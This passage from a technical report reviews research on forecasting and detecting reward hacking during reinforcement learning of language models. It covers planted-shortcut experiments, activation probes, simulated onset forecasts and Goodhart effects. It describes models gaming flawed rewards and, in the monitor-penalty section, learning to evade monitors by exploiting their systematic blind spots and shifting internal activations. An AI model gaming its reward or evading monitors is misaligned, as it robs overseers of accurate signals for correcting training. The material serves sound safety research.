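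The evidence is weak because it comes from four unsuccessful runs of the same agent, all testing variants of one idea for combining rewards. One variant failed outright, another was unstable, and two learned nothing, one of which ended when it ran out of memory. Verma noticed the pattern while working out why they had failed. Even if a clear warning preceded a fall in reward in all four runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 40% (at 95% confidence), and runs this similar provide less evidence than four independent ones.

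Failed runs also provide no evidence about false alarms. An agent that learns to double-check its answers will search more often too, and the rule would interrupt it while it was improving. Verma calls the figure of 1.5 a rule of thumb for these runs. Replaying the rule on logs of successful runs, which usually exist already, would show how often it fires needlessly.

Other collapses have different symptoms. In one of Verma's coding runs, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps and the outputs shrank to about four tokens, so a rule that only looks for increases would have missed it. Yu and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in a Clip-Cov run, whose accuracy dropped from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. The answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Such counts are practically free,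 and a developer can set both an upper and a lower limit on each. In that run the changes coincided with the fall in accuracy, however, so they might have shortened the damage without giving advance warning. (Detectors built specifically for reward hacking are the subject of the next section.)

### A learned estimate of progress

A count, such as the number of search steps, means different things in different tasks. UniIntervene, the robot system from the beginning of this report, instead uses a learned estimate of whether an attempt is making progress. Its network predicts what the camera will see after the robot's current action, then estimates the value of that predicted state. Deng and colleagues trained the estimate on earlier successes and failures, separately from the policy. This separation should help the estimate stay informative, because the policy's updates don't directly reward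 a higher estimate.

The tests of UniIntervene covered five tasks on a real robot arm, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. The main comparison was with HiL-SERL, in which a human operator decides when to step in. UniIntervene reduced the share of robot steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, with a relative reduction of between 48% and 65% on every task. A method that predicts failures, rather than a lack of progress, reduced the share only to 24.6%.

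The average success rate rose from 81% to 88%, which the paper reports as an 8.6% improvement because it divides the gain by 81. Each method had 20 test attempts per task, or 100 in all. The 7-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The saving in human effort is much better established, although an operator who knows the robot will try to recover by itself may also wait longer before stepping in.

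This is the closest to level 4 evidence in this section, because it compares complete training runs with and without the trigger. But UniIntervene also has a recovery policy that HiL-SERL lacks, which might help the robot do well even when interventions are badly timed. Starting the same recovery policy at fixed times, about as often as the trigger does, would show how much the value estimate contributes.

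## Can reward hacking be forecast before it shows in behaviour?

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended task. KL divergence, entropy and behaviour counts can show that a policy is changing, but a policy that has found a flaw may change by the same amount as one that has found a better method. In 2026 several research groups therefore looked for signals that are specific to hacking and, if possible, appear before it.

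To test a forecast of reward hacking, researchers have to define its *onset*, the training step at which hacking counts as having begun. This takes a judgement because hacking usually emerges gradually. It may appear in one answer out of a thousand, then in one out of ten, and finally in most of them. Researchers also have to limit the forecaster to information from before the onset. A program that identifies the onset from the complete log of a finished run is detecting hacking rather than forecasting it.

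### Two definitions of onset

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made hacking easier to date by planting the flaw themselves. In rubric-based training, a language model acts as a judge and scores each answer against a written list of criteria. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to this score when a second judge finds a certain superficial feature in the answer:

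biased reward = clean reward + α × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy trains on the biased reward. The features were particular words, a certain tone (polite closing phrases), praise of the answer itself, and a fixed layout.

The onset is the first step at which two smoothed quantities both reach their thresholds. One is the average gap between the biased and the clean reward. The other is, among answers with a biased reward of at least 0.99, the share that have the feature. Wang and colleagues tried three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gives 12 candidate onsets per run. They used the most frequent one as the reference and reported the earliest and latest as an interval.

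The clean reward cancels out of the gap, leaving α times the share of answers that received the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of the answers had the feature. The onset therefore marks when the shortcut spread, and the answers could still be improving at that point. By the end of training, the shortcuts had done some harm. On a test of instruction following, the policy trained without a bonus scored 33.3, the three that hacked scored between 23.7 and 27.3, and the starting model scored 31.7. On health questions, however, two of the three hacking policies still finished slightly above the starting model. To measure the lead time before harm, a developer would need to date the decline in the clean reward separately.

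*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines onset more simply, as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. If a run never reaches that threshold, the paper uses the run's last step.

Whether an alarm counts as early or late can depend on how onset is defined. Suppose the share of hacking answers rises steadily from 20% at step 300 to 50% at step 360. An alarm at step 330 is 30 steps late if onset means 20%, which is roughly CHERRL's definition, but 30 steps early if it means 50%. Lead times from the two studies are therefore not comparable. By the time a run reaches SimHack's onset, anyone reading a few dozen answers would probably have noticed the problem.

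### Detectors on six hacking runs

The CHERRL experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. There was one run for each combination of task and feature, with four features in all, and the policy learned to hack in six of the eight runs.

Five of the paper's authors each labelled the same 120 answers, without knowing which step they came from, to check whether people could recognise the shortcuts. The answers came from before, around and after the onset in four of the runs. Pairs of authors gave the same label 85% of the time on average, and all five agreed on 85 of the 120 answers. This is good evidence that the shortcuts are recognisable, but weaker evidence for when they began to spread, because ten answers per period in each run are too few to tell whether a shortcut became common at step 460 or step 480.

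Wang and colleagues then tested how well several detectors could find the onset from the training logs. The detectors saw the prompts, answers, criteria and step numbers, and most of them also saw the biased reward, but never the clean reward or the bonus. The table gives each detector's error in steps, with a minus sign if its date was too early:

| Run | Reference onset (interval) | Detection agent | Claude Code with Opus | Reasoning monitor |
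|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | +4 | −8 | −146 |
| Words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | +16 | +35 | +53 |
| Layout, instructions | 301 (301–443) | +82 | −180 | −18 |
| Words, health | 91 (91–95) | −5 | +19 | No alarm |
| Tone, health | 68 (68–79) | +7 | +22 | No alarm |
| Self-praise, health | 460 (460–466) | −6 | −10 | No alarm |

A *monitor* is a classifier or judging model that flags unwanted behaviour. The reasoning monitor was given three answers, with their written reasoning, from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and it judged each step separately. It missed half of the onsets, and a version that was also given the reward did no better. The detection agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing the log, compared early answers with late ones, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut, measured how often it occurred and then narrowed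 down the onset date. Its largest error was on the layout run, where the shortcut spread so gradually that the 12 candidate dates span 142 steps, and the agent's date falls within that span.

Every detector read the log of a finished run, including the steps after the onset, so the negative errors in the table are not lead times. An early date can also be based on the wrong change in behaviour. Another version of Claude Code, using the smaller Haiku model, dated the onset of self-praise on health questions 302 steps too early because it mistook longer answers for the shortcut.

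The test also does not give a false-alarm rate, because the policy hacked in all six runs tested. The evaluation left out the two runs without hacking, which could have served as a check. Even if a detector had raised no alarm on either, its true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 78% (at 95% confidence). The six runs also had the same starting policy and the same kind of planted flaw, and an early version of the agent worked on one of the six logs during development. Accuracy could be considerably lower on new kinds of hacking, or on several kinds at once.

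The missing figures would be cheap to obtain. A pass of the agent over a log costs about 5 cents, so a researcher could cut the log off at every 25th step of a 500-step run and let the agent read each shortened version for about a dollar in total. The first version that sets off an alarm would give a real lead time, and the runs without hacking would give some idea of the false alarms. (A later section discusses practice at OpenAI, which, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, tracks flags for misaligned behaviour across training steps.)

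### Measuring the ability to hack

A policy can only exploit a flaw deliberately if it can tell what the scoring checks and how this differs from the task. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested whether this ability develops before the hacking does. They call it PRIME, after the paper's title, and divide it into three parts:

- judging whether a solution really solves the task;
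- predicting whether the training reward will accept the solution;
- working out how a solution could be accepted without solving the task.

The researchers trained open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete set. The gold reward was its score on a complete set, which was not used in training. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete set and below 0.1 on the complete one.

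As training continued, the pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Most of the hacking came in the last 60 steps, when its rate approached 0.65.

Beigi and colleagues measured the ability in three ways. First, two language models read the policy's written reasoning during training and graded each part of the ability from 0 to 5. Second, at saved checkpoints, the researchers showed the policy a finished solution without test results and asked it directly about each part, and the same two models graded its replies. The third method, explained below, reads the policy's internal activity. The direct questions revealed more of the ability than the written reasoning did, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have underestimated it.

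The policy improved at three skills in a fixed order before hacking became persistent. It first got better at judging correctness, then at predicting the reward's verdict, and then at finding ways to exploit the difference. When a checkpoint showed little hacking but scored high on the direct questions, hacking became common later in training. According to the paper, these scores predicted both the onset and the later severity of hacking better than the current hacking rate alone.

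This result comes closer to a forecast than anything in the CHERRL tests, because a developer could have calculated each score before the hacking began. But the scores and the hacking both rise during training, so a shared trend could explain the result. Controlling for the current hacking rate doesn't rule this out, since the step number alone could predict later hacking while the current rate is near zero. A stronger test would be to compare separate runs at the same step and check whether hacking begins sooner in those with higher scores.

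In other experiments in the paper, Beigi and colleagues removed the internal directions associated with all three parts, and the policy hacked less while keeping most of its programming ability. This suggests that those directions help produce the hacks, but it doesn't show how far in advance they can be used to predict hacking.

They also switched some runs to the gold reward partway through. Visible hacking declined, but the scores on the direct questions stayed high. A trigger based on these scores would have kept firing after the hacking declined, which is a false alarm if the developer wants to predict the policy's behaviour under the current reward. But when they restored the flawed reward, hacking rebounded quickly. The scores may therefore be a better measure of how a policy would respond to a flawed reward than of whether the current reward is flawed.

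A developer needs to know how the score behaves in healthy runs, because a policy that learns to program well should also get better at judging solutions and predicting test results. The paper includes runs with repaired tests and with random rewards, and a developer would have to set the threshold so that the trigger rarely fires in similar runs.

The measurement also takes some computation. Beigi and colleagues set aside 450 problems for it. With one solution per problem, three questions and two grading models, a single checkpoint would require 1,350 replies and 2,700 grades. This is practical every 50 steps, but hardly at every step.

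### Reading internal activations with a linear probe

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes it on to the next layer. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that estimates a property of the text from these numbers:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, w · h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. To fit w and b, a researcher collects activations from examples with known labels, such as answers that hack and answers that don't, and chooses the values that best separate the two groups.

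Running a probe adds very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. For a layer with 4,096 activations, the probe needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion to process that token. Labelling the examples takes most of the effort.

PRIME uses an even simpler probe. For each part of the ability, Beigi and colleagues average the activations of examples graded 4 or 5, then subtract the average for those graded 0 or 1 to get a vector v. The score of a new activation h is how far it extends in the direction of v, (v · h) ÷ ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 3) for high grades and (1, −1) for low ones. Then v is (3, 4), with length 5. The average high-graded activation scores 4.8 and the average low-graded one −0.2, so a new activation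 of (2, 1), which scores 2, is slightly closer to the low grades.

They calculate v once, at a reference checkpoint, and apply it to every checkpoint of the run. This is a reasonable way to study how the ability develops, but if the reference checkpoint comes after the onset, v is available too late to serve as a warning. The developer would then need a v from an earlier run that works on the new one.

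### Activations during an answer

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used probes to flag reward hacking while a model is still writing its answer. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families. They trained one version of each on ordinary instructions, one on examples of reward hacking, and four on mixtures of the two.

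Their monitor first breaks the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. A linear classifier for each monitored layer then estimates the probability of hacking at every token. The monitor averages these estimates across tokens and layers, and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

The monitor was trained only on the versions with 0% and 100% hacking examples, so the mixtures are a genuine test on models it had not encountered. Wilhelm and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of GPT-4o, which read the finished answers. They report the F1 score, which is 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses) and equals 1 if the monitor makes no errors:

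| Hacking examples in the fine-tuning data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The scores on the mixtures are about as high as those on the version with only hacking examples, except for Llama with little hacking data. The monitor therefore worked fairly well on new mixtures of familiar data. However, all these models learned to hack from the same collection of examples, so the results can't show whether the monitor would recognise a different kind of hack.

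An F1 score also doesn't determine the false-alarm rate. A score of 0.90 could mean 90 hits, 10 misses and 10 false alarms, or 100 hits, no misses and 22 false alarms. The score also depends on how common hacking is. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest answers. On 100 hacks and 100 honest answers, its F1 score is 0.90. If only 1% of answers are hacks, as one would expect early in a run, the same monitor scores 0.15 because most of its alarms are false. A developer could still watch the total share of flagged answers, but if hacking rose from zero to 1% of answers, that share would rise only from 10% to 10.8%. Detecting such a small change reliably takes thousands of answers.

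The labels are another difficulty, because the classifiers learned to tell which version of the model an activation came from, and that isn't quite the same as telling whether the answer contains a hack. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, from which researchers can work out the subject. A probe might partly rely on such traces, and would then do worse in reinforcement learning, where a policy discovers a hack by itself rather than training on written examples.

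The paper calls its signals early, meaning early within an answer. In Llama, the estimated probability of hacking was highest near the beginning of the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. A monitor could use these signals to interrupt an answer before the user reads it. To forecast hacking during training, the signal would have to rise at checkpoints whose answers are still honest, but the experiment compared finished models, not successive checkpoints. PRIME is more relevant because it follows one policy through training, although its claim about onset and severity is based on the direct questions, not the activations.

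(Penalising the answers that a monitor flags creates another problem, which the next section covers. As Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point out, a monitor that is useful early in training may later become blind to hacking.)

### Measuring the pressure towards a trait

A developer could measure how strongly training favours hacking, instead of looking for signs of it inside the model. Redwood Research's behavioural selection model describes the underlying idea, that training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the resulting behaviour causes that pattern to be selected. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying selection pressures. It is meant to identify which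 pressures make an unwanted trait more common, so that developers can intervene in the cause.

Explaining why a trait spread is different from predicting that it will. The difference is easiest to see in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to reinforcement learning. For a trait that an output either has or lacks, and with the prompts held fixed, one update changes the trait's share of the outputs by

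change in share = Cov(w, s)

Here s is 1 for outputs with the trait and 0 for the others, and w is the factor by which the update multiplies an output's probability. Suppose 1% of outputs have the trait and an update makes each of them 5% more likely. The share rises to 1.05%, and the covariance is 0.0005.

In the paper's theoretical experiment, the trait earned no reward but tended to occur in high-quality outputs, and it spread with them. The equation reproduced the change in the trait almost perfectly, but w can only be known after the update. With the measured w, the equation is an identity and must match whatever happened, so the agreement mainly confirms that the measurements were correct.

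To turn this into a forecast, one has to assume that the pressure will continue. If each update multiplies the odds of hacking by a constant g, a policy that hacks at a rate p reaches 50% after

ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ ln g

steps. With p = 1% and g = 1.05, that takes about 94 steps. A policy with p = 4% and g = 1.02 needs about 160, although it started with four times as much hacking.

The formula is very sensitive to g, which is hard to measure while hacking is rare. At a hacking rate of 1%, a batch of 512 rollouts contains about five hacks. If the developer estimates g at 1.05 and it is really 1.03, the onset comes at step 155 instead of the predicted step 94. The pressure may also change as the policy learns other things. And if no output has the trait, the covariance is zero, so the developer can't use the calculation to predict a hack that the policy has yet to discover. Trait Selection Decomposition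 would need a similar assumption about future pressures to forecast an onset. Without one, it is better suited to choosing an intervention after a trait has begun to spread.

CHERRL provides a rough test of whether early pressure predicts the onset. For the first 60 steps of each run, Wang and colleagues divided the odds that a good answer had the shortcut by the odds that a poor answer had it. A ratio above 1 means the shortcut was more common in good answers, so training would reinforce both together. The ratio was lowest in the two self-praise runs (0.53 and 0.57), which had the latest onsets, and highest in two of the three runs with the earliest onsets (1.09 and 1.02).

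Across the six runs, the Spearman correlation between the ratio and the onset is −0.83, just short of significance at the 5% level with so few runs. Runs with similar ratios can also have very different onsets. When the researchers varied the size of the bonus, a layout run with a ratio of 0.88 reached its onset at step 316, while a run with a word shortcut and a ratio of 0.87 reached it at step 70. The paper's claim that the relation holds at every size of bonus is too strong if it means that similar ratios give similar onsets. To calculate the ratio, a developer would also have to know the shortcut in advance, which is usually what they are trying to find out in an ordinary run.

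### Simulating a run before it starts

SimHack learns from earlier runs how the pressure changes, instead of assuming that it is constant. Deng and colleagues trained models to write code in an environment with known flaws, and recorded 325 runs with 33 *recipes*. A recipe consists of the starting policy, the order of the training problems, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. The runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours in total.

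In the experiments, the starting rate of hacking didn't determine the onset. Some policies that hacked more before training took much longer to reach 50% than others that had hardly hacked at all. The same starting policy also reached its onset at very different steps when the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of rollouts changed. Even runs with identical recipes differed, so SimHack predicts a range of steps with probabilities instead of a single step.

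The simulator contains no language model. For each training problem it stores three probabilities, namely that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. The starting values come from a sample of the policy's attempts before training. At each simulated step, SimHack draws random attempts from these probabilities for the problems that the recipe schedules, and then updates the probabilities. In simplified form, the update is

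new probabilities ∝ A × old probabilities + B

The symbol ∝ means the simulator rescales the results so they add up to 1. A strengthens or weakens behaviour that is already present, and B can introduce behaviour whose probability was zero, which multiplication alone cannot do. Both depend on the attempts just drawn, including those on other problems, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The researchers fit A and B to a few reference runs, then simulate a new recipe 100 times to get 100 possible onsets of hacking.

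In the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and predicted the onsets of a model with 4 billion. The test covered eight recipes that the simulator had not encountered, with ten real runs of each. For comparison, they also used five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five:

| Method | Error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes | Loss for the 20th percentile |
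|---|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 | 0.079 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 | 0.083 |

If half the runs of a recipe reach their onset by step 200, an error of 11.3% is about 23 steps. The simulation was more accurate than real runs of the same recipe, probably because the onset varies so much from seed to seed that a median of five runs is itself a rough estimate, while SimHack combines information from all its reference runs.

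The last column gives the error in predicting the step by which a fifth of the runs will have reached their onset (lower is better). A cautious developer would care most about this error, and SimHack was hardly better on it than the real runs. The rank correlation is also uncertain, because with only eight recipes its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.37 to 0.97.

This is the best evidence in the section for prediction on new runs, since the recipes differed from the reference runs in model size and often in other settings. However, all the runs drew on the same pool of problems. The simulator stores separate probabilities for each problem, so a developer with new problems would need new reference runs. The researchers also knew about the environment's two flaws and could detect them automatically. A developer who doesn't know what the hacks look like couldn't label the attempts, so the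 forecasts don't extend to unfamiliar kinds of hacking.

Deng and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose an intervention. They simulated many orders for the same training problems and selected those with late predicted onsets. Real runs with these orders confirmed that hacking took 96.6% longer to become dominant, and the models solved more problems without hacking. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse. These experiments provide causal evidence, not just a correlation, because the researchers changed the training order and measured the result. But onset is the point at which half of the attempts are hacks, so some hacking still occurred during the extra training steps.

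A forecast made before the run can't take into account what happens during it, so it can inform a fixed schedule but can't serve as a trigger. It can still help a developer decide when to look more closely. Suppose SimHack predicts that a fifth of runs will reach the onset by step 330 and half by step 400. The developer could check a few attempts per checkpoint at first and many more from step 250, when hacking may already be spreading but has probably not yet become dominant.

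## What happens when the trigger metric is itself optimised?

A metric that gave good warnings while developers only watched it can stop doing so once they act on it. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any pattern found in past data will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Here, the pattern is that the trigger metric moves with the target signal, and the pressure comes from the interventions.

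Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relation to the target. Several often occur together. In the repair company's run they might look like this:

- *Regressional.* A high proxy score is partly luck, so selecting for the score also selects for luck. If the company rates 20 answers from each checkpoint and keeps the checkpoint with the highest average, the winner probably had easier questions or kinder raters than the rest.
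- *Extremal.* Optimisation pushes the proxy into a range that nobody has observed. A reward model that learned from answers of up to 300 words may have found, correctly, that more detail is better. It may then give its highest scores to answers of 900 words, which people hate.
- *Causal.* The developer changes the proxy by a route that does not affect the target. The length penalty in the earlier example did this, because it shortened the answers without making them more useful. Manheim and Garrabrant's own example is a teacher who alters the students' grades.
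- *Adversarial.* Someone with other aims responds to the metric. A contractor who supplies training data, and whose bonus depends on answers staying under 300 words, can simply cut the examples off at 300. A policy can end up in the contractor's position if its reward depends on avoiding an alarm.

Collecting more ratings per checkpoint reduces only the regressional problem. The company could rate 10,000 answers of ordinary length and still learn nothing about 900-word answers.

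### The best of 100 checkpoints

The regressional variant is the simplest to calculate. Suppose the proxy equals the target plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Gao and colleagues give the target value to expect from a checkpoint with a given proxy score:

expected target = proxy score × (target variance) ÷ (target variance + noise variance)

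When the target and the noise have equal variances, half of a proxy score is noise on average. Consider a developer who compares 100 checkpoints from separate runs and keeps the one with the best proxy score. The highest of 100 independent normal values is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the proxy's standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4, so that checkpoint scores on average about 3.5 on the proxy and about 1.8 on the target.

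With 10,000 checkpoints, the winner would score about 5.4 on the proxy and 2.7 on the target. The developer would overestimate the model by more than before, but the model would still be better. Under these assumptions the target always rises with the proxy, so the overoptimisation curve, where the gold reward eventually falls, must have some other cause.

Even this mild selection makes the proxy less informative. Across all the checkpoints, proxy and target correlate at 0.71. Among the 10% with the best proxy scores, they correlate at only 0.38, because the selected checkpoints differ less in their scores while the noise remains. A developer who has already discarded the worst 90% can't rely on the 0.71 correlation to choose among the rest.

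*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes this variant as seemingly the easiest to correct, because Bayes' rule shows how. Suppose checkpoint A scores 3 on a handful of answers, with a noise variance of 4, and checkpoint B scores 2 on many answers, with a noise variance of 0.25. The formula gives an expected target of 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B, so B is the better choice. If all the checkpoints are equally noisy, the correction lowers every score by the same factor and doesn't change which checkpoint ranks first.

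### When errors have heavy tails

The calculation changes if the proxy is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Suppose the proxy is exactly right for most checkpoints, but one in 1,000 triggers a fault in the scoring software. The fault adds a random amount between 0 and 1,000 points, whatever the quality of the model. The more checkpoints the developer compares, the more likely it is that the winner owes its place to the fault:

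| Checkpoints compared | Chance that at least one has the fault | Winner's average target score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.0 |

Choosing from 10,000 checkpoints is no better here than picking one at random.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher proxy scores returns the expected target to its average without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the target has no upper limit, harder selection raises the expected target without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tail of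 the discrepancy determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the metric is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

A limit on KL divergence doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one answer in a million gets a reward that is at least 1,000 points too high, and training makes such answers a thousand times as common. The average reward rises by about a point or more, but the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.006 nats. If the errors were rarer and larger, the policy could gain as much reward with even less divergence. A KL trigger would not fire, and the reward would suggest progress even though the quality of the answers had hardly changed.

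Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences from a chatbot. One of the three distributions was ambiguous, and the other two looked roughly normal. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these in 1% of its answers would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. This is fairly good evidence against very heavy tails in those two models, though no search can cover all possible answers.

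Light tails only help if the error is also independent of the target, and in practice it probably isn't. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one point of average quality and is zero for all others. The proxy is then right on average at every level of quality. But an answer is much more likely to score 6 through a large error than through a quality of 6, so the highest scores go to ordinary answers. However hard the developer selects, the expected quality approaches 1 and no more. (Kwa and colleagues, who devised this example, give the limit as 0. It should be 1, because the better of the ordinary answers need a smaller error to reach a given score.)

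### Three ways a trigger puts pressure on its own metric

A trigger rule can cause its metric to be optimised even if optimisation isn't part of the rule. This happens most directly through a penalty in the reward, as when a developer subtracts points for every answer that a monitor flags. Each update then pushes the policy towards answers that the monitor doesn't flag.

The developer can also use the metric to select data or checkpoints. If the repair company drops flagged answers from training, the bad answers that remain are the ones the metric can't detect. Rollbacks select checkpoints in the same way.

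The metric is optimised most slowly when developers change the training recipe until the alarm stops triggering. Suppose a company tries 100 recipes, of which 50 produce good models, 45 produce bad models with long answers, and 5 produce bad models with answers of normal length. An alarm based on answer length catches 45 of the 50 bad recipes, a detection rate of 90%. The company keeps the 55 recipes that don't trigger the alarm, which lowers the share of bad recipes from 50% to about 9%. This is worth doing, but the alarm can't detect any of the five remaining bad recipes. If the company then cites the 90% detection rate as evidence that its chosen recipe is safe, it is counting the same evidence twice.

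### A-Evolve-Training

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this in an automated search for training recipes. The search used a 30-billion-parameter language model and logic puzzles from a public competition. In each of four rounds, eight AI agents started from the same human-checked code. One reran the baseline to measure noise, and the others each changed something different, such as the data mixture or the learning-rate schedule. Another agent then compared the results and rewrote the search instructions for the next round.

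The proxy was an internal development score. The external target was the score on the competition's public leaderboard:

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Up to round 2, the two scores rose together. In round 3, the agents raised the internal score to between 0.93 and 0.94, mainly by training on equation puzzles. These had been the weakest area, and their score rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. When the system gave these puzzles less weight in training, their internal score fell but the leaderboard score did not.

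The new instructions for round 4 therefore called for changes that might lower the internal score but improve the external one, such as rebalancing the puzzle types. The internal score fell by 0.04 and the leaderboard score rose by 0.01. The final model came 8th of about 4,000 entries, one point behind the best human submission at 0.87.

The two columns correlate at 0.88 because both trend upwards, so the problem is visible only in the changes. From the baseline to round 2, the internal score rose by 0.05 and the leaderboard score by 0.04. In round 3, the internal score rose by 0.09 and the leaderboard score by 0.01.

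The result comes from one campaign that nobody has repeated, and Shi and colleagues report that by round 2 noise between seeds was large enough to make small internal gains unreliable. The step from 0.85 to 0.86 may therefore mean very little. The leaderboard score was more authoritative than the internal score, but it was not fully independent, since the system used it to decide which changes to pursue. But without an external score, the agents would have had no reason to doubt their record in round 3.

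### Penalising what a monitor flags

One would expect a penalty in the reward to make a metric unreliable sooner than selection does. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in three environments with a 4-billion-parameter model that answered without written reasoning. In one, the model writes programs and can exploit a flaw in how the environment tests them. In another, it answers medical questions and earns partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the third, it writes short biographies and can raise its score by inventing facts. The model learned to hack in all three without being prompted to. Wong and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten seeds.

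Most of the comparisons use the programming environment. The two monitors were a probe that reads the model's activations and a much larger language model that judges its answers. A run counted as hacking if exploits outnumbered correct solutions at some point, or if correct solutions fell below half their original rate. With a simple penalty for flagged answers, most runs still counted as hacking. The models also learned little about programming, finishing slightly better than they started when trained with the judge and slightly worse when trained with the probe.

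Wong and colleagues call it *evasion* when a model learns to respond in ways that make the monitor less accurate. They distinguish between exploiting mistakes the monitor was already making and changing internal activations so that a probe no longer reads them correctly. In all the runs with a probe penalty, the model exploited existing mistakes first and changed its activations later, once hacking was already common.

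For comparison, they built simulated monitors by taking the true labels and flipping a random share of them. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed at least as much hacking as real monitors and left the model at least as good at programming, even though the real monitors had been at least as accurate before training.

A model can learn to exploit a monitor's mistakes only if they are systematic. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of hacks at the start of training. The first misses hacks at random, so every hack has the same 90% chance of a penalty. The second always misses one form of hack, which makes up 10% of the total, so that form is never penalised. Training then makes that form more common until the second monitor misses nearly all hacks.

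The accuracy a random monitor needs depends on the rewards. In this environment, a program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests. If the penalty for being flagged is also 3 and the monitor is 90% accurate, a hack earns 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. The two are equal at an accuracy of 82.5%. At 70%, a hack earns 1.4 and an honest attempt only 0.65. The 70% monitor therefore probably looked good partly because the real monitors did so badly.

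Accuracy before training was also a poor guide when Wong and colleagues compared four judges. All four did similarly well on a fixed test set. During training, the more capable judges lost less accuracy, and the models trained under them hacked less. The model trained under the most robust judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% under the standard judge. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict helped one of them and harmed another. These results show that a developer can't choose between monitors by their accuracy on old answers alone, though four judges are too few to establish that capability makes the difference.

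### Stronger penalties and dropped samples

The developer must also decide how much influence the monitor should have. Wong and colleagues measured this influence as the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. They varied it by weighting the penalty at half, one or two times the reward for a correct solution, by lowering the threshold for a flag, and by making the penalty either fixed or proportional to the monitor's score.

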